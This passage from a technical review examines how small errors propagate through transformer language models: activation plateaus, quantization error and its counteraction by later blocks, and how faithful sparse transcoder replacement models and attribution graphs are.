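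They argue that the true values of $p$ may be higher, because the directions they used only approximate the model's features. They tested this on a two-layer noise-removing network whose features they knew exactly. Perturbations along its true features gave a $p$ of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave 2.3 to 2.6, similar to the values for the language models. The comparison is loose because this network had random weights and only two adjustable numbers.

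A high $p$ is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, some directions found by maximizing $p$ did not otherwise behave like features.

### Rival explanations

The output measure can create part of a plateau. When Giglemiani and colleagues perturbed GPT-2's activations just before the unembedding, where no later block could correct the error, the KL divergence still followed a step-shaped curve. KL divergence grows quadratically for small errors, which flattens the start of the curve. Distances between activations avoid this problem and still show plateaus, so saturation of the output probabilities can't be the whole explanation.

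Giglemiani and colleagues found, however, that the start of the curve rises in a straight line when measured as a distance, with a slope that varies from case to case. *Chaos in reason* also reports a nearly linear response to tiny perturbations. A plateau is therefore a range of low gain in which a small error still has a proportional effect.

Normalization could also bend the curve, but far too little to explain slopes above 10. Halfway along a straight line between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the activation is only 71% as long as at either end. Its direction turns fastest there, and after normalization only the direction matters. This would produce a maximum slope of only about 1.3. Plateaus also appear when researchers rotate activations at constant length. In the 2025 experiment on GPT-2 Large, a version without LayerNorm produced almost identical curves. That version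 had been fine-tuned from the ordinary model, so other components might have taken over LayerNorm's role.

An explanation based on unusual activations is harder to exclude. The model would probably never produce the midpoint between two real activations, so a sharp change there might only reflect behaviour outside the range it was trained on. However, the curve flattens again as the output settles near that of the second prompt, which is evidence against simple erratic behaviour.

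Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe a version of this explanation that fits the same data. Real activations may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and later layers may push nearby points back onto it. Such a model would absorb small errors without correcting individual features. Their values of $p$ would still show that the model treats some directions specially, but would not explain why. The choice between these explanations matters more for a theory of features than for knowing whether an error fades.

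### Tests on newer models

In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in all six models they tested, including Gemma-2-9B. Janiak and colleagues had reported similar results for several other model families "with a notable exception of Gemma". They did not say which Gemma model they had tested or how it behaved instead, so the two results may not conflict. *There are walls in Language Models*, Jimenez's exploratory study of the larger Gemma 3 27B, reports abrupt changes of behaviour between separate regions at layer 40. Jimenez is less confident that other models have the same structure.

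Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins along the directions that researchers use for steering. When they adjusted the strength of a steering vector to move the activation from one basin into another, a model became significantly more likely to produce words in the target language than with a fixed strength. This evidence is useful because it connects the basin boundaries to a change in what the model writes.

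*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) seems to be evidence against absorption. It finds that regions with the same predicted token can be highly fragmented, and that perturbations of around $10^{-10}$ can alter the bits of an activation. The fragmentation appeared when the top two tokens were almost tied. Near such a tie, the top token can flip repeatedly while the KL divergence hardly changes, so a stable region doesn't guarantee an identical output.

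### What a plateau means for approximation error

When Giglemiani and colleagues moved real activations in one layer of GPT-2 small towards other real ones, the curve first departed noticeably from a straight line after a move of length 12 or so on average, and it was steepest at about 21. A typical activation in that layer had a length of 56, so errors below about a fifth of the activation's length were mostly in the linear range, and the steepest part came at a little over a third. These averages give a rough idea of scale, but they come from one layer of a small model, and some activations lie much closer to a boundary.

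Suppose that the late-layer change is 5% of its full size when $\alpha$ is 0.2, 10% at 0.4 and 50% at 0.5. Doubling the error from 0.2 to 0.4 adds five percentage points, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 adds forty. An engineer who tested only the first two sizes would wrongly conclude that a slightly coarser approximation was safe. The errors of end-to-end SAEs in GPT-2 small behaved much like this.

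To find out how much larger the error could get before it leaves the stable region, a researcher can scale the actual error to 0.5, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times its size and measure the KL divergence each time. If the response is linear, the KL divergence should grow by a factor of 2.25 between 1 and 1.5. If it grows by much more, some tokens have probably reached a boundary. The mean can stay low even when a few tokens have a high KL divergence, so it isn't enough to check the mean alone. For example, if 98% of tokens have a KL divergence of 0.01 and the other 2% have one of 2, the mean is only 0.05.

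When the error is scaled, its direction should stay the same, because a model that tolerates random noise may not tolerate a particular error. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) makes a related distinction for computation in superposition, where a layer can be reliable for randomly chosen sets of features and still fail on sets chosen to break it.

Late layers absorb less of an error because plateaus form gradually and an error introduced near the end passes through few blocks. Most of these experiments also changed only the last token's activation, at one layer. A quantized model or a full replacement model has errors at every position and every layer, and errors that would each stay inside a stable region could together cross its boundary.

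## Errors added at every layer in quantized models

Quantization is a good natural experiment on error propagation because rounding adds a small new error in every block, and the quantized model can be compared exactly with the original. Researchers can also inject a vector into the activations, but it enters at only one layer and they have to choose its direction.

Chen and colleagues used this experiment to ask why rounding does so little harm. They rounded the attention and MLP weights of Qwen3-32B to NVFP4, a four-bit format from Nvidia. The format divides the weights into groups of 16 and scales each group so that its largest weight is about 6. It then rounds each scaled weight to the nearest of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, keeping its sign, so 2.4 becomes 2. They didn't adapt the rounding to the model, so a clever rounding method can't explain their results. Most of the measurements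 use 64 passages of 512 tokens from each of three datasets: web pages, Wikipedia articles and school mathematics problems.

### Trained and untrained models

After the last block, the error in the residual stream was 5.5 times as long in randomly initialized copies of Qwen3-32B as in the trained model, and 6.7 times as long relative to the stream. The rounding error was about 9.5% of the size of the weight matrices in both, so the closeness of the rounded weights to the originals doesn't explain the difference. Over the second half of the network, the relative error rose by about 0.0015 per block in the trained model and 0.0045 in the untrained copies.

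Other models gave similar results. The final relative error was 7.9 times as large without training as with it in Qwen3-8B, 5.9 times in OLMo3-32B, 4.0 times in Google's Gemma3-4B and 3.7 times in OLMo3-7B. In OLMo3-7B, the absolute error was 20.2 times as long before training as after. That factor is larger than 3.7 because the untrained model also had a much longer stream, so relative error is the fairer comparison.

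A model can also become harder to quantize as it trains, though. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, rounded hundreds of checkpoints from published training runs to three or four bits. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the increase in loss from rounding grew early in training and then stayed nearly level for trillions of tokens. It grew sharply once the developers began to reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained small models on 10 to 100 billion tokens, the final increase was about the same regardless of the amount of data.

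These results concern the loss, and an untrained model performs so poorly that errors can hardly make it worse. The results are therefore compatible with the finding that training slows the growth of errors in the residual stream. But a fully trained model can still be easier to damage than one of its earlier checkpoints.

### Counteraction

Let $\Delta u_\ell = r_\ell + s_\ell$ again be the total error in a block's update. The error after the block is $e_{\ell-1} + \Delta u_\ell$, and taking the squared length gives

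$$\|e_\ell\|^2 - \|e_{\ell-1}\|^2 = \|\Delta u_\ell\|^2 + 2\langle e_{\ell-1}, \Delta u_\ell\rangle .$$

The first term on the right always increases the error. The second reduces it if the update error points against the inherited error, an effect Chen and colleagues call counteraction. Over the first 48 blocks of the trained Qwen3-32B, the second term cancelled 50.2% of the first. In the untrained copies, it did not exceed 0.16% of the first term at any block.

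The two errors don't have to point in nearly opposite directions for this to happen. The share of new error that a block cancels is

$$-2\cos(e_{\ell-1}, \Delta u_\ell)\,\frac{\|e_{\ell-1}\|}{\|\Delta u_\ell\|} .$$

If the inherited error is four times as long as the update error, a cosine of about $-0.06$ between them cancels half of the new error. Counteraction can therefore look negligible in a plot of the cosines when its effect is large.

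The exact recursion for relative error, given earlier, also accounts for the stream's growth. Chen and colleagues summed its three terms over all 64 blocks on web text. Counteraction cancelled 63.4% of the added relative error, and updates that lengthened the stream by pointing along it cancelled another 18.4%. Their totals imply that the added error alone would have brought the squared relative error to about 0.17, and that the two reductions left about 0.03. The final error was therefore about 0.18 times as long as the stream, instead of 0.42 times.

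The 18.4% understates how much the growing stream helps, because an update at right angles to the stream also lengthens it. The recursion subtracts that effect within the added-error term, before the percentages are calculated.

These sums measure what happened in one run, so they can't show what the error would have been without counteraction. To find out, Chen and colleagues altered the quantized run in blocks 17 to 48, where counteraction was strongest. At each block, they turned the update error perpendicular to the inherited error without changing its length. This made the final relative error 2.94 times as large. In a second test, they reversed each update error that pointed against the inherited one, which made the final error 8.41 times as large. The KL divergence rose sharply in both tests.

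The first test better estimates how much counteraction contributes, because reversed update errors reinforce the inherited error, which is worse than having no counteraction.

Removing counteraction also indirectly raised the total of the added-error term 4.3-fold, because later blocks responded more strongly to the longer inherited error. The same test on Qwen3-8B slightly more than doubled the length of the final error.

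### Why the update error opposes the inherited one

A quantized block could counteract the error it inherits in two ways. Rounding the block's weights might happen to produce a source error that opposes the inherited one, or the block might respond to the inherited error with a change that opposes it. Chen and colleagues ran each quantized block on both the clean and the altered stream to tell these possibilities apart.

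The response supplied 99.9% of the cancellation, even though the source error was on average 84% as long. The cosine between the source error and the inherited error stayed within 0.02 of zero at every block, while the response opposed the inherited error in 83% of blocks. Measuring the response of the original block instead of the quantized one hardly changed the result, so the trained blocks already had this tendency before rounding.

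Unquantized models show the same tendency. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, each layer's update pointed partly against the previous layer's update, typically with a cosine between $-0.15$ and $-0.3$. When they scaled the earlier update from zero to twice its normal size, the next layer's opposition changed almost in proportion.

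Patrawala and colleagues also examined the Jacobians of blocks in Llama 3.1 8B. For a small error $e$, the response opposes the error if $e^\top J e$ is negative. Only the symmetric part of the Jacobian matters for this, because

$$e^\top J e = e^\top\,\tfrac12(J+J^\top)\,e .$$

About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues of that symmetric part were negative. When an error lies along one of their eigenvectors, the block's response opposes it, and at an eigenvalue of $-1$ the response cancels the error completely in that direction. A random error has a part along every eigenvector, so the block will usually oppose it unless the positive eigenvalues are much larger in magnitude than the negative ones.

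Blocks shrink some directions more than others. Patrawala and colleagues took the 50 eigenvectors along which the previous layer's update was strongest, which together held at least 15% of its variance. Their eigenvalues formed one cluster near $-1$ and another near 0.5. The researchers suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and that the next layer, which can use more context, removes the wrong ones and leaves the rest intact. They did not test this directly. If it is right, rounding errors may shrink because they resemble features that don't fit the context, but no experiment has established that either.

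In Qwen3-32B, the update errors pointed against the inherited errors in 82.5% of blocks, while the updates themselves pointed along the stream in 65.6%. Csordás and colleagues interpret an update that points against the stream as one that erases features, so a general tendency to erase whatever the stream contains doesn't fully explain the counteraction.

Both groups find that models learn the behaviour during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, neighbouring updates showed no consistent opposition after 5% of training, but some appeared by 21%. In two Pythia models, the cosine between inherited and update errors was near zero at the start and mostly negative at the end. It remains unknown why training produces the behaviour, though Chen and colleagues mention the randomness of training as a possible cause.

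GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models were the two families without opposing updates. Chen and colleagues did not include either, so it is unclear whether counteraction limits rounding errors in them. Many of the perturbation experiments described earlier used GPT-2, so their results may be a poor guide to how well newer models absorb errors.

Counteraction doesn't depend on how the rounding is done. In Qwen3-4B, GPTQ and AWQ, two common methods that use sample text to choose the rounded weights, gave almost the same cosines across the blocks as simple rounding. Stronger counteraction didn't always mean a better quantized model, because the final error also depends on how much error each block adds.

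Rounding the activations instead of the weights also produced counteraction. On web text, rounding only the weights of Qwen3-32B gave a KL divergence of 0.044, rounding only the activations gave 0.039, and rounding both gave 0.080. The combined figure is close to the sum of the other two, as expected if the two kinds of error pointed in unrelated directions, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small error.

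### Positions where the error escapes

Counteraction does not keep the two runs close to each other at the few token positions, mentioned earlier, where rounding changed the stream's length by more than half. Chen and colleagues excluded 0.28% of positions across 15 combinations of model and dataset, but only 0.08% for Qwen3-32B on web text.

The estimate of counteraction depends heavily on the worst positions. It averages 30% across all positions, but 57.7% when 0.08% of them are left out and 51.8% when more than a tenth are left out. That 0.08% lowers the average so much because the recursion uses squared errors, so a few enormous values can dominate the sum. The main estimate of about half fairly describes an ordinary position, but it doesn't apply to these failures.

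A large change in the residual stream's length sometimes ruins the prediction at that position and sometimes barely affects it, so an engineer who cares about rare failures would also need to check the output there.

Different rounding methods seem to make large errors on largely the same inputs. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of three- and four-bit methods in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Two methods' errors on the same web texts had an average correlation of 0.82. The magnitude of the residual stream in the original model also helped predict which texts would have large errors, so an engineer could look for risky inputs before quantizing the model.

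### Why the top tokens usually survive

Any error left after the last block passes through the output layer. In Qwen3-32B, differences in angle made up 89% to 99% of the squared relative error, depending on the layer. The final rotation averaged 12.5°, but the stream's angle to a typical token's row of $W_U$ changed by only 0.16°.

Chen and colleagues derive this reduction from the geometry of high-dimensional space. Let $\alpha$ be the rotation of the stream and $\theta_k$ the original angle between the stream and the row for token $k$. If the stream keeps its length, the token's logit changes by the fraction

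$$\frac{\Delta z_k}{z_k} = (\cos\alpha - 1) + \tan\theta_k\,\sin\alpha\; q_k .$$

The number $q_k$ measures how far the rotation goes towards or away from that token's row. For a rotation in a random direction, $|q_k|$ averages about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, or roughly 1/90 in this model, which explains the predicted factor of 90 mentioned earlier.

Suppose one token has a logit of 15 and a row at 75° to the stream. Another token's row has the same length but lies at 88°, so its logit is about 2. A rotation of 12.5° shrinks both logits by 2.4%, which leaves their order unchanged. The random term typically changes the first logit by 0.9% and the second by 6.9%.

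In absolute terms, however, the two random changes are almost equal, at 0.135 and 0.140. Softmax depends on absolute differences between logits, so the smaller percentage change for high-ranked tokens can't by itself explain why their probabilities are steadier. They are steadier partly because a token's log-probability changes by roughly its own logit change minus the probability-weighted average of all tokens' logit changes. A token with a probability of 0.9 has 90% of the weight in that average, so most of its own change cancels out.

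In the same example, random logit changes of about 0.14 will almost certainly not displace a top token that is 2 logits ahead of the next one, but they can easily displace one that is only 0.1 ahead. This fits the earlier finding that the top token in Qwen3-32B changed fairly often even though the KL divergence was small. About 85% of the ten most likely tokens stayed in the top ten.

The reduction also appears in other models. Across six models and three datasets, the stream rotated by 5.8° to 21.7°, while its average angle to the token rows changed by 0.09° to 0.39°.

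### Measured gains and model size

Zhou and colleagues measured how much each block amplifies the error it receives, and how this changes with model size. They used GPTQ to round the weights of five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of benchmark performance that each model kept, after subtracting what guessing would score.

| Bits per weight | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
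|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| Three | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| Two | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

Size made the most difference at three bits, so they studied propagation there. Their recurrence, $R_\ell^2 \approx G_\ell R_{\ell-1}^2 + Q_\ell$, has a gain $G_\ell$ and a source error $Q_\ell$ for each block. They measured $G_\ell$ by running the original block on the clean and the altered stream, and $Q_\ell$ by running the original and the quantized block on the clean stream.

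They then started from zero error and applied the measured values block by block. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the reconstructed errors matched the real ones with an $R^2$ of 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. On GSM8K, $R^2$ was 0.92, and the match was visibly worse at some layers of the 8-billion-parameter model.

Inherited error made up most of the total in the early, middle and late thirds of the models. This alone isn't evidence of amplification, because inherited error would make up 95% of the squared total after 20 blocks even if every gain were 1 and every block added the same source error.

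In the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, the gains stayed above 1 through much of the middle of the network. In the larger models, they were mostly close to 1 or slightly below it, apart from isolated peaks. Even a small difference can matter if it persists over many blocks. If ten blocks each have a gain of 1.1 on the squared error, the error vector becomes 1.6 times as long, not counting any new error those blocks add.

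Larger models also had smaller source errors at most layers, although neighbouring sizes didn't always follow this order. Zhou and colleagues conclude that both advantages help larger models, but they do not estimate how much each contributes. Running the recurrence with a large model's source errors and a small model's gains could provide an estimate.

The gains may be unreliable because they come from squared errors summed over all tokens and channels. In the same study, an error ratio pooled this way ranked models of different sizes no better than chance. A few very large channels might dominate the gains too. Measurements on typical channels also showed less accumulated error in larger models, which supports the general conclusion, but they did not measure the gain separately.

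The size of the source errors also depends on the input text. A weight vector with error $\delta w$ produces a source error of $\delta w \cdot x$ on an input $x$. With $x = (10, 1)$, a weight error of $(0.1, 0)$ changes the output by 1, but one of $(0, 0.1)$ changes it by only 0.1. Zhou and colleagues found that the same rounded weights produced larger relative source errors on GSM8K than on Wikipedia text or HellaSwag. The main reason was that activations on the mathematics problems had more of their energy in the directions of the weight errors.

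Chen and colleagues found a second reason in Qwen3-32B. In the later blocks, the stream was shorter on GSM8K than on web text, so each update and its error were larger relative to the stream. When they rescaled the updates from block 36 onwards to match the ratio on web text, the final squared relative error on GSM8K fell from 0.121 to 0.062. A test on web text alone could therefore underestimate the error that a quantized model accumulates on mathematics.

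### Following one block through both calculations

The two papers use the word "interaction" for different things, which can make them seem to disagree. Chen and colleagues describe a strong interaction between old and new errors, while Zhou and colleagues report that their "interaction" term is small and leave it out of their recurrence.

In Zhou's calculation, the block function includes the skip path. The propagated error is therefore the inherited error plus the block's response to it, $e_{\ell-1} + r_\ell$. Any counteraction between these two vectors is already part of the gain. So is the growth of the stream, because the gain compares relative errors. With $\rho$ again for the length of the response relative to the inherited error, and $c$ for the cosine between them,

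$$G_\ell = (1+\rho^2+2c\rho)\,\frac{\|h_{\ell-1}\|^2}{\|h_\ell\|^2} .$$

A made-up block shows how the calculations agree. Suppose the stream has a length of 100 and contains an inherited error of length 10. The block adds an update of length 14, which brings the stream to a length of 102. Its response to the error has a length of 3 and a cosine of $-0.14$ with the inherited error. The source error has a length of 2.5 and is perpendicular to both. The new squared error is

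$$100 + 9 - 8.4 + 6.25 = 106.85 ,$$

so the error grows from 10 to about 10.3. Dividing by $102^2$ gives a squared relative error of 0.01027, compared with 0.01 before the block.

The recursion of Chen and colleagues divides the change into three parts:

$$0.01000 + \underbrace{0.00128}_{\text{added error}} - \underbrace{0.00081}_{\text{counteraction}} - \underbrace{0.00020}_{\text{longer stream}} = 0.01027 .$$

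Counteraction cancels 63% of the added error here and the longer stream 16%, close to the averages in Qwen3-32B. The recurrence of Zhou and colleagues reaches the same total with a gain and a source error:

$$\underbrace{0.967}_{G_\ell} \times 0.01000 + \underbrace{0.00060}_{Q_\ell} = 0.01027 .$$

A block can therefore strongly counteract the inherited error even when its gain is only slightly below 1. If the response were perpendicular to the inherited error, the gain would be 1.048. This small difference compounds across blocks. If the relative error started at zero and the gain and source error stayed the same from block to block, the relative error after 64 blocks would be 0.13 with counteraction and 0.49 without it.

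Zhou's interaction term is the weight error acting on the inherited error. If rounding changes the response by about a tenth, this term has a length of about 0.3 in the example. Its square is then less than 0.1% of the total, so the recurrence can leave it out. The recurrence also leaves out any overlap between the source error and the propagated error. Chen and colleagues measured near-zero cosines between source and inherited errors, which suggests that this overlap is usually small too, at least with four-bit weights.

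### Larger and more structured errors

The blocks can counteract errors only if they still compute roughly what they did before quantization, and with two-bit weights they may not. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares four-bit and two-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B on simple factual questions, focusing on those that the original model answered correctly and the four-bit model got wrong.

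In the two-bit model, more than 30% of the MLP gate inputs had the wrong sign, so many hidden units were active when they should have been inactive, or the reverse. The MLP outputs had almost no similarity to those of the original model. In the four-bit model, the outputs still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the originals, even on these failed questions.

Zhou and colleagues then copied activations from the original model into the quantized models. In the four-bit model, replacing the activation at the last token of the question's subject in an early layer restored much of the right answer's probability. The same replacement did almost nothing in the two-bit model, because the later blocks could no longer use the information. Reducing the errors inherited from earlier blocks would therefore not have fixed the two-bit model.

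The two-bit and four-bit errors also differed in direction. The overlap between the 50 main directions of the error and the 50 main directions of the original activations was about 0.8 for two-bit errors and about 0.3 for four-bit errors, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. Two random sets of 50 directions in 4,096 dimensions would score only about 0.01, so four-bit errors lie much more in the directions that the model uses than isotropic noise does, although the paper describes them as resembling random noise. This is another reason to avoid using isotropic noise as a stand-in for them.

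A large update can also weaken counteraction in a model with intact weights. Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer's opposition to the previous update began to diminish once they amplified that update to more than twice its normal size. Models that run their blocks in a loop may be another difficult case, since *LoopQuant* (2026) reports that errors build up in them over successive passes.

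Errors from interpretable replacements might accumulate more than rounding errors do. In quantized Qwen3-32B, source errors had no consistent direction relative to the inherited error. A sparse network that leaves out similar information at every layer might produce source errors that reinforce each other, and the same gain would then lead to a much larger total error.

A replacement model also removes some of the components that counteract errors. Patrawala and colleagues found that MLP updates opposed the updates of both the preceding MLP and the preceding attention part, whereas attention updates mostly reinforced each other. A transcoder that imitates an MLP well on clean inputs may not respond to errors as the MLP does. If it doesn't, errors could grow faster in the replacement model than in a quantized model with source errors of the same size.

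## Errors added at every layer in sparse replacement models

A transcoder may not respond to errors from earlier layers the way the original MLP does, so the measured quality of a set of transcoders depends on whether they are tested with each other's errors in their inputs.

### Three ways to test the same transcoders

Suppose every MLP $m$ in a model has a trained transcoder $T$. Let $x$ be an MLP's input in the original run and $\hat x$ its input after earlier replacements have altered the residual stream. The error in the transcoder's output is its source error, $T(x) - m(x)$, plus its response, $T(\hat x) - T(x)$. The three tests include different parts of this error.

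| Test | Errors it includes | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | One transcoder's source error, to which the later original MLPs respond | How errors from different transcoders combine |
| All layers, clean inputs | Every transcoder's source error, but no responses from transcoders | Whether transcoders amplify or counteract inherited errors |
| All layers, errors passed on | Every source error and every response | Whether errors in some layers cancel errors in others |

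Perfect transcoders would introduce no errors and so pass all three tests. With good but imperfect transcoders, the two all-layer tests should still roughly agree, as long as the responses stay small. The one-layer test will look better because it includes fewer errors. Multiplying its average KL divergence by the number of layers gives a fairer comparison, since KL divergences roughly add when errors reach the output in unrelated directions.

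### When training and testing differ

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares all three tests on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The researchers trained per-layer transcoders with 8, 16 or 32 active features to minimize the KL divergence at the output. They trained some with one layer replaced at a time, some with all four replaced and clean inputs, and some with all four replaced and errors passed on to later layers. The table gives the increase in next-token loss over the original model's 2.71.

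| Training condition | Loss increase in the matching test | Loss increase in a different test |
|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 (all four at once) |
| All layers, clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 (errors passed on) |
| All layers, errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 (clean inputs) |

The transcoders trained on clean inputs had the lowest loss of any full replacement when they were also tested on clean inputs. When their inputs included errors from earlier transcoders, the loss more than doubled, to between about 5.6 and 6.2. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

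The third row is more surprising. These transcoders did badly when the researchers improved their inputs by removing the inherited errors. They had evidently learned to compensate for particular errors from earlier layers. The output was fairly accurate, but the individual transcoders were not faithful copies of their MLPs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had warned of a similar risk for SAEs trained on a model's output, whose reconstructions might produce the right prediction through different computations in the later layers.

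The features were also less reproducible. When the researchers retrained the per-layer transcoders with a different random seed and matched each feature to its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.44 for transcoders trained on the output and 0.81 for those trained in the usual way, to reconstruct each MLP's output.

The transcoders trained one layer at a time could not learn such compensation. With all four in place, the measured damage was 0.56 to 0.99, compared with 0.52 to 0.76 for four times their one-layer damage. If the errors had been aligned, the damage could have reached 16 times the one-layer figure, or 2.1 to 3.0. The errors therefore did a little more damage together than separately, but the damage mostly added up. Four layers are too few to tell how this would continue in a deep model.

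The paper's own method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts and keeps only the parts that matter for the current token. It was much more consistent, increasing loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in all three tests. The researchers attribute this consistency to the method reusing the MLP's weights and nonlinearity, and to training that removed many different combinations of parts.

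However, replacing a single layer did nearly as much damage as replacing all four. If the damage from different layers added up, a method that did 0.42 of damage with all four layers replaced would do only about 0.1 with one. Similar scores in the three tests rule out the kind of compensation that the transcoders learned, but the errors could still be large or dependent on each other.

### Running the full replacement model

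Ameisen and colleagues trained their cross-layer transcoders on clean inputs, then ran them in a full replacement model, where errors from each layer pass to later layers. Attention runs normally on the altered residual stream, and the transcoders receive kinds of input they never saw in training.

The 50% agreement in the 18-layer model was measured on a deliberately difficult set of tokens, those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a token accuracy of 59% for a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features in the 12-layer GPT-2 small. The two figures may cover different kinds of tokens, so they don't show that the shallower model is easier to replace.

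Both are far below the agreement in the four-bit Qwen3-32B, which kept the original's top token at 87% to 92% of positions. Larger source errors explain at least part of the difference. The best transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. This measure is usually a share of the MLP output's squared length. If it is here, the error was about a third as long as the output.

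### Matching one prompt exactly

Ameisen and colleagues call their single-prompt version, with its frozen attention and normalization, the local replacement model. Its correction at each layer and token position is a constant:

$$c_\ell = m_\ell(x_\ell) - T_\ell(x_\ell) .$$

An exact match after the correction is added does not show that the transcoder approximates the MLP well. A transcoder that always returned zero would also give an exact match, because the correction would supply the MLP's entire output.

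The correction also doesn't guarantee that the local model responds correctly to a change. Suppose an MLP computes $x^2$ and its transcoder computes $0.8x$. At $x=1$ the outputs are 1 and 0.8, so adding a correction of 0.2 makes them match exactly. If a researcher raises $x$ to 1.1, the MLP's output rises by 0.21 but the corrected transcoder's rises by only 0.08, because the correction is a constant and doesn't change the transcoder's slope.

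These wrong slopes accumulate over layers just as activation errors do. Let $\delta_\ell$ be the change that a small intervention causes in the original stream after block $\ell$, and let $\hat\delta_\ell$ be the change in the local model. Let $J_\ell$ and $\hat J_\ell$ be the Jacobians of the two models' block updates. With per-layer transcoders, the gap $\Delta_\ell = \hat\delta_\ell - \delta_\ell$ is

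$$\Delta_\ell = (I + \hat J_\ell)\,\Delta_{\ell-1} + (\hat J_\ell - J_\ell)\,\delta_{\ell-1} .$$

The first term is the gap inherited from earlier layers, as the local model transforms it. The second is a new gap caused by this layer's wrong slopes. The corrections $c_\ell$ don't appear because they are constants. They remove all the error from the activations and none from the predicted effects of interventions. (A cross-layer transcoder adds further terms, because features from earlier layers also contribute to each update.)

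Even a transcoder that needs no correction can wrongly predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose that layer 1 of a model detects "Copenhagen" and layer 2 uses this to detect "Denmark". A cross-layer transcoder could use a single layer-1 feature to write both results. It would reproduce every activation, but if a researcher erased the "Copenhagen" signal between the layers, the original model would lose "Denmark" while the transcoder would still write it. Lange argues more generally in a forum discussion that a one-layer cross-layer transcoder cannot be faithful to a two-step circuit.

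### How predictions worsen with distance

Ameisen and colleagues measured this gap in the 18-layer model. They applied the same perturbation to the original model and the local replacement model at one token position, then compared the resulting changes in activations at later layers. The perturbations were random directions, directions that transcoder features respond to, and changes to a feature at an earlier layer. They consider the last kind the most realistic.

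One layer downstream, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, which means the difference between them was about 63% as long as the actual change. These figures are consistent with a predicted change that had the right length but pointed about 37° away from the actual one. For other starting layers and kinds of perturbation, the cosine similarity one layer downstream was between about 0.6 and 0.8.

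Over longer distances, the direction gradually became less accurate, while the errors in length could become what the researchers call "catastrophic". They describe the predictions as reasonably good a few layers downstream and much worse many layers downstream. The test also favoured the local model, because the researchers froze attention in the original model too. In normal use, the original model's attention would change in response to the perturbation, and the local model can't reproduce that change.

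They suspect that the frozen normalization divisors cause the errors in length. In the original model, a perturbation that lengthens the stream also increases the divisor, which limits the perturbation's effect on the next component. A small perturbation in a random direction barely changes the stream's length, so this explanation requires perturbations that are large or lie partly along the stream. The same problem could arise if transcoders don't counteract errors the way MLPs do, and the experiment does not distinguish between these two causes.

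One layer downstream, per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error than cross-layer transcoders, but their errors accumulated slightly faster after that. Larger cross-layer transcoders did worse than smaller ones, slightly in direction and more clearly in length, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs better.

In many case studies, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed a group of features and saw the effects they had predicted. Those findings seem hard to reconcile with the results above, but the case studies were a much less strict test of the local model. The researchers usually changed several related features at once, often by more than their full original value, chose the layer range that gave the largest effect, and checked mainly whether later features went up or down.

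Some of those checks were almost certain to pass, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from the fixed weights between them. If a graph contains the path A → B → C, suppressing A will nearly always reduce B, so only the effect on C really tests the explanation.

A broader test moderately supported the graph's predictions. On 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is useful for choosing which features to investigate, but the effect sizes it predicts could still be wrong.

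### When lower reconstruction error doesn't help

The poorer predictions of larger transcoders suggest that reconstruction error is the wrong measure of faithfulness. The pruned MLPs of Shabalin and Piotrowski also suggest this, because they had a higher reconstruction error than transcoders but a lower KL divergence. Their advantage depended on the trained linear map. Without it, keeping only the 50 or so most active neurons did badly by both measures. In Gemma 3 4B, it left more than 100% of the variance unexplained, which is worse than always predicting the average output.

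Adding more trained terms to the map reduced the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

A low KL divergence isn't enough either. The four-layer experiment showed that transcoders trained to minimize KL divergence can score well by compensating for each other. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their linear map partly on KL divergence, so the map might have done something similar.

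Their comparison of Jacobians avoids this problem and is more relevant to interventions, since the difference $\hat J_\ell - J_\ell$ is what makes the predictions wrong. In the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoders did, without any trained correction. The transcoders' agreement came mostly from features that closely copied a single neuron. These features accounted for over half of all feature activations in late layers, but a much smaller share in early ones. The remaining features mostly didn't match the Jacobian and varied more between training runs.

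An explanation that depends on early-layer features is therefore uncertain for two reasons. Fewer of those features correspond to something stable in the MLP, and their effects pass through more layers.

### What a long path leaves out

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are active features, input tokens, correction terms and output logits. An edge's weight is the source feature's activation times the fixed weight between the two features, so a feature's total input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

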